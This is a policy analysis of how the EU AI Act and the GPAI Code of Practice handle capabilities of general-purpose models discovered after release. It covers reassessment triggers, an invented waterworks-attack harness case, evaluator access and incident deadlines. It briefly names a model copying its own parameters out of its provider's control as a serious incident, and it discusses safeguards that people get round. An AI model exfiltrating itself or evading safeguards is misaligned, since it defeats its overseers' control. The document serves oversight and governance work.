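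It is doubtful that the Commission would designate the model in the example, because Recital 111 calls for an overall assessment and the customer has shown a gain on only one task. Matching a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations may also count for less each year, because the standard of comparison rises as the field advances. The longer it takes somebody to find an ability to attack waterworks in an old model, the harder it may be to argue that the model is among the most advanced, even though the ability remains just as dangerous when newer models are better at it. The Commission would have a stronger case for designation if thousands of businesses were using the model.

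The extra duties begin only when the Commission informs the provider that it has designated the model. After six months, the provider may ask the Commission to reconsider, giving new and detailed reasons. If the Commission refuses, the provider may ask again six months later. The Act sets no similar timetable for reassessing models outside the systemic-risk class. Under the guidelines, providers of models below the threshold should track training compute throughout the model's life, but the guidelines include no similar recommendation for tracking its abilities. These providers must keep their technical documentation, including test results, up to date in case the AI Office asks for it, unless they release the model under a free and open-source licence and meet the conditions for exemption.

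The Commission has provided more clearly for later discoveries in one unusual case, where a provider argues that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The provider cannot base this argument on its safeguards, because the Commission still counts a risk that needs safeguards as a risk. If the Commission accepts the argument, the provider must notify it again when the underlying facts change substantially, or when the information behind the decision turns out to have been seriously incomplete or wrong. A newly discovered ability could easily meet either condition.

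### A discovery about a model with systemic risk

Article 55(1) already applies to the provider of any model in the systemic-risk class, so no new decision is needed for such a model. The European Commission summarises the article as four duties. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing such as red-teaming. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those that may stem from the model's "development, placing on market, or use". It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the equipment it runs on against theft and attack.

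The best argument that Article 55 contains a duty to reassess is that it covers risks from a model's "use", which nobody can finish assessing before people have used the model. The recitals support this reading. According to recital 110, systemic risks can arise throughout a model's lifecycle and are affected by, among other things, its access to tools. The clearest passage is on the European Commission's *Recital 114* page. Providers should evaluate their models "in particular" before first placing them on the market, which implies that some evaluations take place later. They should also assess and mitigate risks continuously, for example through post-market monitoring. Recital 115 extends this to cybersecurity and also covers serious incidents that happen despite a provider's efforts to prevent them.

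Article 55(1) does not explicitly require providers to review or update an assessment. Article 9 does require review and updating for high-risk systems, and Article 53 requires providers to keep a general-purpose model's documentation up to date. A provider's lawyer could argue that the legislators deliberately left such a requirement out of Article 55, and that a recital cannot add it.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because the duty to assess and mitigate has no end date, and it would make little sense if a provider could ignore a danger it learned of a month after release. The European Commission also rejects that reading, stating in its guidelines that providers must assess and mitigate systemic risk continuously throughout each model's lifecycle. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will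 base its enforcement on them, so a provider that treated its assessment as closed on release day would be taking a considerable risk.

It is much less clear what a provider must do after a particular discovery, and by when. Suppose an independent researcher publishes the harness from the earlier example, and it works on a model with systemic risk. The provider can hardly leave it out of its next assessment, but Article 55 does not specify whether the provider must repeat its tests that week or may wait for a review already planned for the autumn. Nor does it specify whether a short written note would be enough if the harness seems to add little. The guidelines envisage ongoing measures combined with more thorough ones "at regular intervals and before key decisions" in the model's lifecycle, but the timing of the more thorough measures does not depend on what outsiders discover.

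Article 55 also does not specify how actively a provider must look for new capabilities. Recital 114 mentions post-market monitoring only as an example of continuous assessment, while Article 72 makes it a separate duty for providers of high-risk systems. Article 55 expressly requires speed only for serious incidents, which providers must report without undue delay. The European Commission counts serious security breaches as such incidents, including a model copying its own parameters out of the provider's control. A capability that has not yet led to harm or to such a breach is not an incident. Article 55 therefore supports a duty to keep the assessment current, but it does not require providers to reopen the assessment within a set time after a particular discovery. Providers and regulators have had to work out those details elsewhere, chiefly in the Code.

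### New versions and other firms' changes

A continuous duty is useful only if the law treats an updated model as the same model. Otherwise, a provider could release an update and argue that earlier discoveries concerned a different product. The Commission ruled out this argument in its guidelines. It considers that a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, the main training on a large amount of data that gives a model its general abilities. Anything the provider develops from that run, before or after release, is part of the same model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the guidelines with the Commission's earlier working paper, notes that the final text applies the compute test for a new model only to downstream firms, not to the original provider.

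This broad definition keeps old discoveries relevant to new versions, but it has two drawbacks. First, an updated version does not count as a new model placed on the market for the first time, so recital 114's emphasis on testing before that moment gives no separate reason to test the update. The provider must still test it under the continuous duty, but the timing of that duty is vague. Second, under a transitional rule, providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, and the European Commission says this covers such models for their entire lifecycle. A version released in 2026 but developed from an older model's pre-training run would therefore seem to benefit from the later date.

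A downstream firm that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change. The table applies the guidelines to the model from the earlier example, for which a third of the training compute is about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

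| Change to a model trained with 4 × 10²⁴ operations | Total training compute | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A customer adds a harness | 4 × 10²⁴ | Same model and provider; no presumption |
| The provider fine-tunes it with 4 × 10²¹ | 4.004 × 10²⁴ | Same model and provider; no presumption |
| The provider trains it further with 7 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Same model; the presumption applies and the provider must notify |
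| Another firm fine-tunes it with 4 × 10²¹ | 4.004 × 10²⁴ | The other firm does not become a provider |
| Another firm trains it further with 2 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ | The other firm becomes the provider of the modified model; no presumption |

If the original model poses systemic risk, the law presumes the same of a modified model that passes the one-third test. The firm that modified it must then notify the Commission and carry out the duties in Article 55. The Commission reasons that the original provider could not reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the risk. This suggests that the Commission expects the original provider to consider smaller modifications, though it does not say so outright.

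Firms that neither know nor can estimate how much computing power was used to train the original model use a third of a legal threshold instead. For a model without systemic risk, this is a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²². In the example, a firm that didn't know the training total would therefore reach the limit with a fortieth of the computing power that a firm that knew it could use.

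A more serious weakness is that the amount of computing power used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much the model changes. Davidson and colleagues found large gains from fine-tuning that usually took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used in the original training, far below the one-third threshold. The European Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet the criterion and describes it as primarily forward-looking. Because the criterion is only indicative, the Commission could still treat a firm as a provider after a modification that used little computing power but had dramatic results. In its *General FAQ*, however, the Commission tells firms that they become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", and then repeats the one-third figure. The firm in Tallinn that builds an assistant for waterworks would almost certainly remain outside the rules for model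 providers, whatever new ability its software brings out. If the underlying model poses systemic risk, the duty to assess that ability stays with the developer in California, which may not know that the ability exists.

Fine-tuning through an API is a borderline case because the downstream firm supplies the examples, but the original provider runs the training and usually keeps the parameters. The Commission thinks control of the parameters may be an important factor in deciding which of the two has modified the model.

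The rules for classifying models in Article 51, including the 10²⁵ threshold, are unchanged in the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which includes the Digital Omnibus, a law simplifying parts of the AI Act. The Omnibus did postpone the rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, according to Mondaq. The Act's most explicit duties to review risks after sale are therefore not yet in force. The Commission's page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives 18 July 2025 as the publication date and lists no revision. Mondaq's update gives the date as 18 July 2026, which is probably an error.

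## When the Code of Practice requires a new risk assessment, 2024 to 2025

Article 55 sets no timetable for a provider to respond to a newly discovered capability. The safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice specifies which events require a new risk assessment, what it has to cover and when the AI Office gets to see it. But the chapter leaves some gaps, including one concerning abilities that a model had all along.

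### A voluntary code and its signatories

The European Commission states in its questions and answers on the final Code, last updated in July 2026, that the Code creates no obligations of its own and only helps providers meet those in the Act. For providers that sign, however, the Commission focuses its checks on whether they keep to the Code, according to its *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

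Samwald and colleagues wrote into the chapter's objectives that adherence to the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. In principle, the European Commission could find that a provider had followed every measure and still breached Article 55. That seems unlikely, since the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

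A provider that does not sign the Code must report its own measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. The European Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing those measures with the Code's. It warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to test their models. A non-signatory that reviewed its assessments once a year would therefore have to explain why that was enough when signatories generally report on their best models every six months. Signatories may withdraw at any time, but the Act's duties would still apply to them.

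In September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 signatories, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. Besides the large developers named earlier, the list included Aleph Alpha, Cohere, IBM and ServiceNow. It does not show which of the 21 signed the safety chapter, which is optional for firms that neither have nor plan a model with systemic risk. Meta was not on the list; it announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign, according to *AI Act* (2025), a guide to the Code by the law firm UGGC Avocats. The chapter's drafters had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties.

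### What a provider writes down before release

A signatory's Framework describes how it manages systemic risk across all its models, and a Model Report shows how it applied that procedure to a particular one. What happens when a capability is discovered after release depends heavily on what the signatory wrote in these documents.

The Framework must set measurable risk tiers, based on what a model can do, for each of the four systemic risks that the Code singles out (Measure 4.1). At least one tier must be beyond what the model has reached. A tier for cyber offence might be the ability to break into half of a set of simulated networks without human help.

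The provider then decides whether each risk is acceptable, with a safety margin built in. The margin must allow for capabilities that improve after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out everything the model can do, and safeguards that people get round or switch off. Samwald and colleagues give no figure or formula for the margin and require only that it be "appropriate" to the risk. It serves the same purpose as the safety buffer that Davidson and colleagues recommended, and its size is just as hard to set.

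In the Model Report, the provider must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable. Under Measure 7.2, it must also state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This may be the chapter's most useful requirement for discoveries after release, because the provider has to identify what evidence would undermine its case at a time when doing so doesn't risk losing existing customers. The AI Office normally has the statement by the day the model goes on sale.

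The weakness is that the provider chooses the conditions under which its case would fail. If the condition is that "our internal tests" show the model at the next tier, a customer's test that shows this with a better, publicly available harness would not meet it. The customer's test would count if the condition covered "any test with any publicly available harness".

### Small tests, large tests and the five grounds

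Under Measure 1.2, the provider keeps assessing the model after release with "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, which need not meet the chapter's standards for full evaluations. It runs them at trigger points that it has described and justified in its Framework. These can depend on time, training compute, the stage of development, user access, inference compute or affordances. For example, a provider might retest a model every three months, or whenever it lets customers connect a new kind of tool. A customer who builds something new, such as a harness, will not set off trigger points tied to the provider's own decisions. A test every three months might detect what the harness lets the model do, but only if the testers know about the harness and use it.

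The results of these tests feed into a larger decision, together with post-market monitoring and information about serious incidents. If they are worrying enough, the provider must widen its assessment or start a full one. Measure 7.6 describes when that point has arrived. A signatory must update its Model Report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its justification for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". Samwald and colleagues give five examples of such grounds:

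1. One of the conditions that the provider stated in advance has come about.
2. The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially or will do so, for instance through further training, new tools or more inference compute.
3. The way people use the model or build it into systems has changed materially or will do so.
4. A serious incident or a near miss has occurred with this model or a similar one.
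5. Something has happened that casts serious doubt on the assessment itself. The old tests may no longer represent real use, or testing methods may have improved materially.

Together, these grounds cover the four kinds of discovery described at the start. A harness that a customer adds falls under the second ground and usually the third. Rare behaviours will often come to light through the fourth, and a large increase in users falls under the third. An ability that testers failed to elicit falls under the fifth. The fifth ground is unusually broad because a better testing method can be enough by itself, before anyone has tried it on the model in question. Had the Code existed in 2022, the discovery of the prompt "Let's think step by step" would have been a reason to reassess every model that developers had tested without it.

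Taken literally, the fourth ground is surprisingly broad, since any near miss with any similar model, including a competitor's, would call for an update. The parallel rule for Frameworks, in Measure 1.3, is narrower. It requires a provider to review its Framework every 12 months, or sooner if there are reasonable grounds to doubt that the Framework is adequate or that the provider is following it. An incident or near miss counts as an example of such grounds only if it is likely to indicate that a model's risks are unacceptable. The general test in Measure 7.6 probably implies a similar limit, since a trivial near miss does not materially undermine anything, but the example does not state it.

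### The full reassessment and the decision that follows

The provider must base an update to the report on a full assessment. It must identify the systemic risks again, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and repeat the process. It may reuse any parts of the earlier assessment that are still appropriate, so if the discovery concerns hacking, it would not normally have to repeat its biological tests.

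Appendix 3 requires testers to draw out the model's capabilities in the new tests at least as well as the attackers they are worried about could. They must also match the harnesses and tools with which people are expected to use the model. These include ones already in use with similar models, such as a downstream firm's harness, if the provider knows of them and cannot rule out a similar use. The drafters consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. The provider must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless it searches early and finds none or the model counts as "similarly safe", a category explained below.

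If the provider concludes that the risks are unacceptable, or foreseeably will be soon, Measure 4.2 requires it to restrict the model's availability, or to withdraw or recall the model, "as necessary". The provider must also add safeguards and then reassess the risks. Safeguards could include filtering what users send and receive, training the model to refuse certain requests, or limiting API access to customers whose identity and purpose the provider has checked. An unfavourable reassessment may come too late to have much effect on copies that people have already downloaded.

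Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026), a German trade report, describes a July 2026 meeting at which the AI Office told signatories it would accept "marginal risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict requirements for evidence and procedure. A provider could use such a clause to argue that a newly found ability adds little danger because competitors' models have it too.

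The Code is less clear about what should happen to the model while the tests are running. Signatories promise to keep a model on the market only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. The discovery casts doubt on the determination made before release, but the provider has not yet made a new one. No measure expressly requires the provider to suspend the model in the meantime. But Measure 1.2 commits it to continuously adjusting its safeguards based on monitoring and light tests, and Measure 4.2 applies as soon as an unfavourable result is reasonably foreseeable. Under either measure, a provider would struggle to justify doing nothing until the final report.

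Once the provider has confirmed an updated report, it has five business days to give the AI Office access to it (Measure 7.7). A report is confirmed once it has the approvals required by the provider's own governance rules, so the provider controls when the five days begin. To facilitate a model's release, the provider may take up to 15 more business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and receives an interim report without delay. The interim report must contain the justification and the conditions under which that justification would fail.

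### Two speeds

| Event | Deadline in the Code |
|---|---|
| The provider plans a change to the model that calls for an update | Full assessment and updated report before the change reaches the market |
| The provider learns of any other ground for an update | "A reasonable amount of time" |
| Six months pass since the last report on one of its most capable models | Updated report, with three exceptions |
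| A model that serves as a safety reference for another loses that status | Six months to find a new reference or fill in the missing assessment |
| The provider confirms an updated report | AI Office receives access within five business days |

The first two rows set different deadlines for the same increase in capability. A provider that wants to give its model a new tool must finish the assessment first. If a customer builds an equivalent tool, the provider has a reasonable time to update its assessment, but Samwald and colleagues do not say how long that is. The wording also differs, since an assessment of a planned change "needs" to be complete before release, whereas an update after a discovery "should" be complete within a reasonable time.

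The difference has a practical reason. A provider can postpone its own launch until the tests are finished, but it can't postpone a discovery that has already been made. A rigid deadline could also lead to hurried tests that miss the extent of the problem. For the public, though, the discovery is more urgent than the launch, because people can already use the ability while the testers work. The Code does set short limits elsewhere, giving a provider between two and 15 days to make a first report on a serious incident. A fixed period for a preliminary judgement, with longer for the full assessment, would have met the objection about hurried tests.

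### Every six months, with exceptions

Even without a new discovery, a provider must send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months on each model that is among its most capable on the market. Measure 1.2 also requires a full assessment for each of these updates. The assessment can catch discoveries that the provider earlier overlooked or thought too small to report.

Three exceptions weaken the six-monthly update requirement. The provider can skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities "and/or" affordances have not changed since the last report, if the provider will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every systemic risk identified. The requirement also stops applying to an older model once it is no longer among the provider's most capable. Customers may keep using that model for years, but the provider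 then has to update the report only if one of the grounds in Measure 7.6 arises.

The exception for an imminent release saves a provider from writing a report that it will soon replace. However, it depends on a forecast of the release date, and the Code does not state what happens if the release is delayed. The AI Office would also not necessarily learn much about discoveries in the old model from a report on the new one.

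The "similarly safe or safer" exception lets one thorough assessment serve several models. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains three models together, as Anthropic does with Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the developer shows that the largest is safe and applies similar safeguards to a smaller one, it does not have to assess the smaller one from scratch. Appendix 2 sets three conditions for the smaller model. The provider must not foresee any materially different way in which it could cause large-scale harm. The model must score no higher than the reference model (here, the largest) on suitable quick benchmarks, apart from minor differences that do not materially raise the risk. The provider must also know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk.

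Relying on a reference model saves a good deal of work, but an undiscovered ability in that model can undermine several assessments at once. Quick benchmarks might miss the ability in both models, making them appear equally safe. The risk is greater with older reference models. A model placed on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's full assessment, provided that its developer knows enough about it and has no other reason to think its risks unacceptable.

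A discovery can provide such a reason. The reference model then loses its status, and the provider has six months to find another reference for each model that relied on it, or to carry out everything it had skipped for those models. If the technique behind the discovery also works on those models, the provider would have grounds to update those models' reports under the ordinary rule in Measure 7.6, and could not reasonably wait for the six months to run out.

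The wording of Appendix 2 differs between published copies. The PDF includes architecture and affordances among the differences that a provider must consider. The web version by Zacherl (2025), in *Code of Practice*, and the copy in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* mention only capabilities, propensities and safety mitigations. A smaller model with access to more tools than its reference model might therefore pass under the shorter list but not under the PDF's. Zacherl, one of the drafters, says that the official PDFs are authoritative and that any discrepancy on his site is an error, so providers should use the longer list.

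### A customer's harness: an invented case

Suppose a signatory releases a model on 2 March 2026. The provider's cyber test consists of 50 simulated attacks on industrial networks, and its Framework sets the next risk tier at 25 completed attacks. With the provider's own harness, the model completes 14. The provider sets a safety margin of five attacks and states in its Model Report that its justification for accepting the risk would no longer hold if the model completed 20 or more with any harness available to outsiders. Then a software firm in Tallinn builds a harness for testing the defences of waterworks.

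| Date in 2026 | What happens | Attacks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | The provider releases the model and submits its report | 14 of 50 |
| 1 June | The Tallinn firm tells the provider that its harness finds flaws that earlier tools missed | – |
| 5 June | The provider repeats its automated test with the new harness | 23 of 50 |
| 8 June | It begins a full reassessment and restricts security work to customers it has vetted | – |
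| 3 July | Its own testers and an outside team finish, after improving the harness further | 27 of 50 |
| 24 July | With new filters in place, it judges the risk acceptable and confirms the updated report | 4 of 50 |
| 31 July | Last day to give the AI Office access to the report | – |

The result on 5 June meets the condition that the provider stated in March, so the first ground for an update applies. The second and third probably apply too, because the customer has given the model new tools and put it to a new use. The result is still below the tier of 25, so without a margin and a stated condition, the provider could have argued that nothing important had happened.

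The provider could also have argued that the score was statistically uncertain. If the 50 tasks are a random sample of possible attacks, a score of 23 has a standard error of about 7 percentage points (the square root of 0.46 × 0.54 / 50). The model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 32 to 60 per cent, which extends below the provider's limit of 40 per cent and above the tier at 50. Because the provider wrote its condition in terms of a test score, it has to reopen the assessment without first resolving that uncertainty. This was sensible, because better elicitation in the longer June tests takes the score past the tier.

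The 20 business days from 8 June end on 3 July, if one ignores public holidays. Designing the filters and testing them against attacks takes three more weeks, so the provider completes its update on 24 July, 49 days after its own test confirmed the problem. Whether that is reasonable depends largely on the restriction of 8 June. Seven weeks would look very long for an ability to attack waterworks if the provider had left access open to everyone during that time.

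If the provider had built the same harness itself to sell as a feature, it would have had to complete the assessment before offering it to any customer, whereas the Tallinn firm's customers may have had the harness since May.

If the new harness instead raised the score only to 18, that would be four more successful attacks than the AI Office knows about, but it would not meet the stated condition. The provider would have to decide whether the increase from 14 to 18 is "material". If it decided not, the AI Office would ordinarily learn of the increase on 2 September, when the six-monthly report is due, though even that would depend on the first exception.

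### An ability that has not changed

That exception applies when a model's capabilities, propensities "and/or" affordances "have not changed" since the last report. The "and/or" is ambiguous. On one reading, a provider could skip the update because the model's propensities were unchanged, even if the model had gained a dozen new tools. Nobody is likely to defend that reading for long, because the exception would then almost always apply. If all three must be unchanged, the exception is unavailable with the Tallinn harness, because the Code counts access to tools as an affordance.

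The exception is harder to apply to a pure discovery. Suppose nobody adds a tool, but a researcher finds a new way of wording the request that raises the score from 14 to 18. The model could have done this in March, so its capabilities have not changed. The provider only knows more about them. Read literally, the exception would excuse the provider from reporting even though its last report has turned out to be wrong.

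The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a method for such problems, though it concerns the part of the Code on who within a firm is responsible for risk. It interprets a measure first by the ordinary meaning of its words, then by the surrounding text and related law, and then by its purpose. It also considers two general principles of EU law, proportionality and *effet utile* (preferring a reading that gives a rule practical effect).

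The ordinary meaning and part of the surrounding text favour the provider. The Code's glossary describes elicitation as work to measure the full range of capabilities that a model can likely attain, which implies that a capability exists before anyone measures it. The fifth ground for an update refers to an assessment that is "materially inaccurate", so the drafters knew how to describe a mistake about an unchanged model but did not do so in the exception.

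Interpreting the exception by its purpose leads to the opposite conclusion. Samwald and colleagues included a recital in which signatories accept that all measures serve the assessment and mitigation of systemic risk, and that interpretation by purpose is "particularly important" because AI develops so quickly. The exception presumably exists to avoid duplicating a report that is still accurate. Another recital, on proportionality, releases signatories from duplicating assessments only while those are "still appropriate", and a report that understates what a model can do does not meet that condition. On balance, the better reading is that a provider may skip the update only if the capabilities are still as it last reported them. However, a provider's lawyers could adopt the literal reading in good faith. The AI Office could settle the matter with a sentence of guidance, since signatories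 have accepted that the chapter must be read in accordance with such guidance.

The answer will often not matter, because the exception releases a provider only from the six-monthly update. The provider must still respond to grounds for doubt, a separate duty with no exceptions. A large discovery therefore requires the provider to reopen its assessment under the fifth ground, even when the exception applies. If the researcher's wording had raised the score to 23, for example, the provider would have had to do so under the first and fifth grounds, whether or not anything in the model had changed.

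The gap remains for small discoveries, which can add up. Suppose one new prompt raises the score from 14 to 16, a second to 18 and a third to 19, all within half a year. A provider that considers each on its own may reasonably find none of them material. Together they cover five of the six points that separated the model from the stated condition, yet the AI Office still has a report with a score of 14. A periodic review would be the natural time to add up the increases, but on a literal reading of the exception, that review is not required.

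### What the drafters changed and what remains in dispute

The AI Office started drafting the Code in July 2024. According to the European Commission, the process involved three rounds of consultation, over 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. The third draft, published in March 2025, contained 16 commitments for providers of models with systemic risk, and the final version has ten. The drafters also merged and reorganised the text, so the lower count does not by itself mean weaker duties. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that they used that round mainly to streamline, clarify and simplify.

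The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had no key performance indicators, which would have given the AI Office set measures for checking whether providers were doing what they had promised. Its drafters "sharpened" the reporting commitments instead and told readers not to expect indicators in the final text. That makes the Model Report, and the rules on when a provider has to update it, more important. Firms began preparing for these duties before the text was final. METR (2025) published a template for a Framework based on the third draft and revised it in August 2025 to follow the final Code, with sections on timing and on similarly safe models.

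Providers could object to a fixed six-monthly report because it takes skilled testers away from other work even when nobody has discovered anything. They could also complain that the Code goes beyond the law, since Article 55 mentions no such interval. The Code addresses the first objection with three exceptions and by allowing providers to reuse work that is still appropriate. On the second, the Commission's position is that the Code describes only one way to comply, and a provider that prefers another interval can decline to sign and justify its choice. That is formally correct, though the provider would then face more requests for information. Some fixed date is still necessary if the AI Office is to hear about a model whose provider never finds its own justification undermined.

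The opposite complaint is that the provider decides whether something has "materially undermined" its justification. It has an incentive to decide that nothing has, because otherwise it faces weeks of testing and perhaps restrictions on a product that is earning money. A decision not to update also produces no report, so the AI Office may not know there was a decision to make.

The wording offers some protection because a signatory must act if it has reasonable grounds for doubt, which is a more objective test than whether it feels any doubt. The Commission can compare the facts with the five examples and with the conditions the provider wrote down before release. Under Measure 10.1, signatories must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments and be able to show them to the AI Office on request. A considered decision not to reopen an assessment after a serious warning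 is surely one of those decisions, although the measure does not mention it.

The AI Office has to know about a development, such as a new harness, before it can ask why a provider left its report unchanged. When the chapter came out, its chairs and vice-chairs warned in a statement, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, that the Office seemed to lack the capacity to follow the frontier of AI development. They said its staff were exceptional but few and always working to urgent deadlines, so it was "nobody's job" to scan for new trends. They recommended creating a technical foresight unit and expanding the AI safety unit to 100 people.

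The chairs also asked for a way to make emergency amendments to the chapter, effective immediately, in very rare cases. The Commission has committed to reviewing the Code at least every two years, and its General FAQ provides for formal updates in between. But the Commission will invite signatories to sign any new text, so a provider could refuse to sign an update that set a fixed deadline for responding to discoveries.

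## How discoveries in use reach the model's provider, 2024 to 2026

Under the Code, once a provider "becomes aware" of a discovery, it has a reasonable time to respond. A discovery that the provider neither hears about nor notices triggers no duty, so signatories also commit to looking for discoveries and to giving outside testers access to their models. The AI Act requires much less of the firms that build on a model, even though they are often the first to see what it can do.

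### What a signatory has to monitor

Measure 3.5 of the Code commits signatories to "appropriate" post-market monitoring. They must gather information about a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances and effects, and use it to judge whether the risks might have become unacceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update. Each Framework also includes an estimate of when the signatory will have a model above the highest risk tier that any of its models has reached. Signatories promise their best efforts to collect evidence for this estimate, which experience with released models should improve.

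Samwald and colleagues list 11 examples of monitoring methods. Some depend on other people coming forward, such as feedback forms, anonymous reporting channels and bug bounties (payments for reporting flaws). In others, the provider seeks out information by talking regularly with people the model affects, supporting academic research and public leaderboards, or searching software repositories, known malware and online forums for signs of how people use the model. The rest use information that mainly the provider holds, including logs of the model's inputs and outputs, breaches of its terms of use, and chains of thought (the model's written working) that customers cannot see.

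Which method works depends on who made the discovery and what they did with it. The provider could have found the Tallinn firm's harness for testing waterworks by searching repositories if the firm had published it. If the firm sold it privately, the provider would have had to spot it in the logs or hear about it from the firm or one of its customers.

Signatories have to take the 11 examples into account but need not use any particular one. The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something better. A large provider could hardly claim that a feedback button was enough, but two providers could do very different amounts of monitoring and both call it appropriate. The measure does require a provider that builds its model into its own products, such as a chatbot or coding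 tool, to monitor the model there too.

### Access for independent evaluators

The most demanding part of Measure 3.5 requires a signatory to give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, along with its chains of thought where these exist. The signatory must also let evaluators use the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Some developers keep a "helpful-only" version, trained to follow instructions but not to refuse dangerous ones.

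Access to the helpful-only version helps evaluators tell an inability from a refusal. Suppose an evaluator asks the public version to find flaws in a pump controller, and it declines 50 times out of 50. The evaluator learns that the safeguard held against those 50 requests, but not whether the model could find the flaws. If the helpful-only version finds them in 30 attempts out of 50, only the safeguard keeps the public from using that ability. The provider would then need to know how easily people can get round the safeguard.

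A provider can give access through an API, on its premises or on hardware it supplies, or it can satisfy the requirement by publishing the model's parameters. The requirement does not apply to a model that counts as similarly safe to or safer than another model for the risk in question. A provider that has already skipped part of the usual assessment for a smaller model can therefore also decline to give these outside testers access to it.

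The provider may not train its models on evaluators' tests without permission, and it may not retaliate against evaluators, legally or technically, for testing or publishing. Evaluators lose this protection if they deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential data, endanger the public, use their findings as a threat or ignore the provider's disclosure procedure. That procedure may not delay publication for more than 30 business days after the provider learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary.

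In the invented case from the previous section, the Tallinn firm told the provider about its harness on 1 June 2026. If an external evaluator had done so instead, the 30 business days would have ended on 13 July, ignoring public holidays, before the provider finished its updated report on 24 July. The provider could probably have asked for longer, because publishing details of how to attack waterworks would materially increase the risk. But the public might hear about a less dangerous discovery before the AI Office received an updated report.

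Providers choose the evaluators using criteria they must publish. The AI Office has begun work on a common standard. At an online workshop on 15 July 2026, it presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposed system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Participants suggested clarifications, including on how to score financial and management independence, and the Office says its views may change as the field develops. A common score would make it harder for a provider to choose only weak or friendly evaluators. It would leave open who pays them, since free access to a model does not cover salaries and an evaluator that depended on the provider's money would not count as independent.

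### Incidents have deadlines and harmless discoveries do not

The Code is much stricter about harm. Under Commitment 9, signatories must track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. Under Measure 9.1, they must consider the same 11 monitoring methods for this purpose. They must also check sources such as police and media reports, research papers and incident databases, and tell downstream firms and users about any direct channels for reporting an incident.

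Measure 9.3 sets the deadline for the initial report according to what the model's involvement led to.

| Result | Time to make an initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of the model's parameters | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

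The deadlines allow for exceptional circumstances and start when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved. Reading in the newspaper that a waterworks has failed does not by itself start the two-day deadline. But the provider does not need proof of a connection. A suspicion with "reasonable likelihood" is enough, and the involvement may be indirect.

The initial report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model and the evidence of its involvement, along with what the provider is doing about the incident and what it recommends that the authorities do. Until the incident is resolved, the provider must send an update at least every four weeks. A final report, due within 60 days of the resolution, must add an analysis of the root cause and any connected patterns from post-market monitoring, such as data on near misses. According to a recital, reporting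 an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, a provision presumably meant to give lawyers less reason to delay reports.

None of these deadlines applies when somebody discovers a capability without causing harm. If criminals used the Tallinn harness to put a waterworks out of action, the provider would have two days to report it. If a researcher used it to take over a replica of the waterworks in a laboratory, the result would arrive early enough to prevent such an attack, but the provider would only have to reassess the model within a "reasonable" time. A near miss at the real waterworks would also be a ground for reassessment, but it has no reporting deadline of its own.

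Providers could reasonably have longer to assess a newly reported capability than an incident. It is usually clear whether an incident has happened, but a claim about a new capability may be exaggerated, and somebody has to test it. The provider could still send the AI Office a short notice within days of receiving a credible warning.

### Learning from conversations

User conversations give a provider that runs its own service a great deal of evidence about what its models can do, but no staff could read millions of them, and customers would object if they tried. *Clio* (2024) describes Anthropic's system of the same name (short for "Claude insights and observations"), which uses language models to group conversations and describe each group. Analysts can then study the descriptions without reading individual conversations.

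*CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information might be extracted from such summaries, sets out the steps in Clio's design:

1. A language model reads each conversation and writes down particular facts about it, such as what the user asked for. It has instructions to leave out anything that would identify a person.
2. The system groups similar descriptions into clusters and summarises each cluster.
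3. It discards clusters that contain few conversations or users, for example fewer than 50 conversations.
4. A language model checks each remaining summary for personal details and grades it from 1 to 5. A summary with names or locations gets a 1, and one with only general details gets a 5.
5. The system arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can move from broad subjects to narrow ones.

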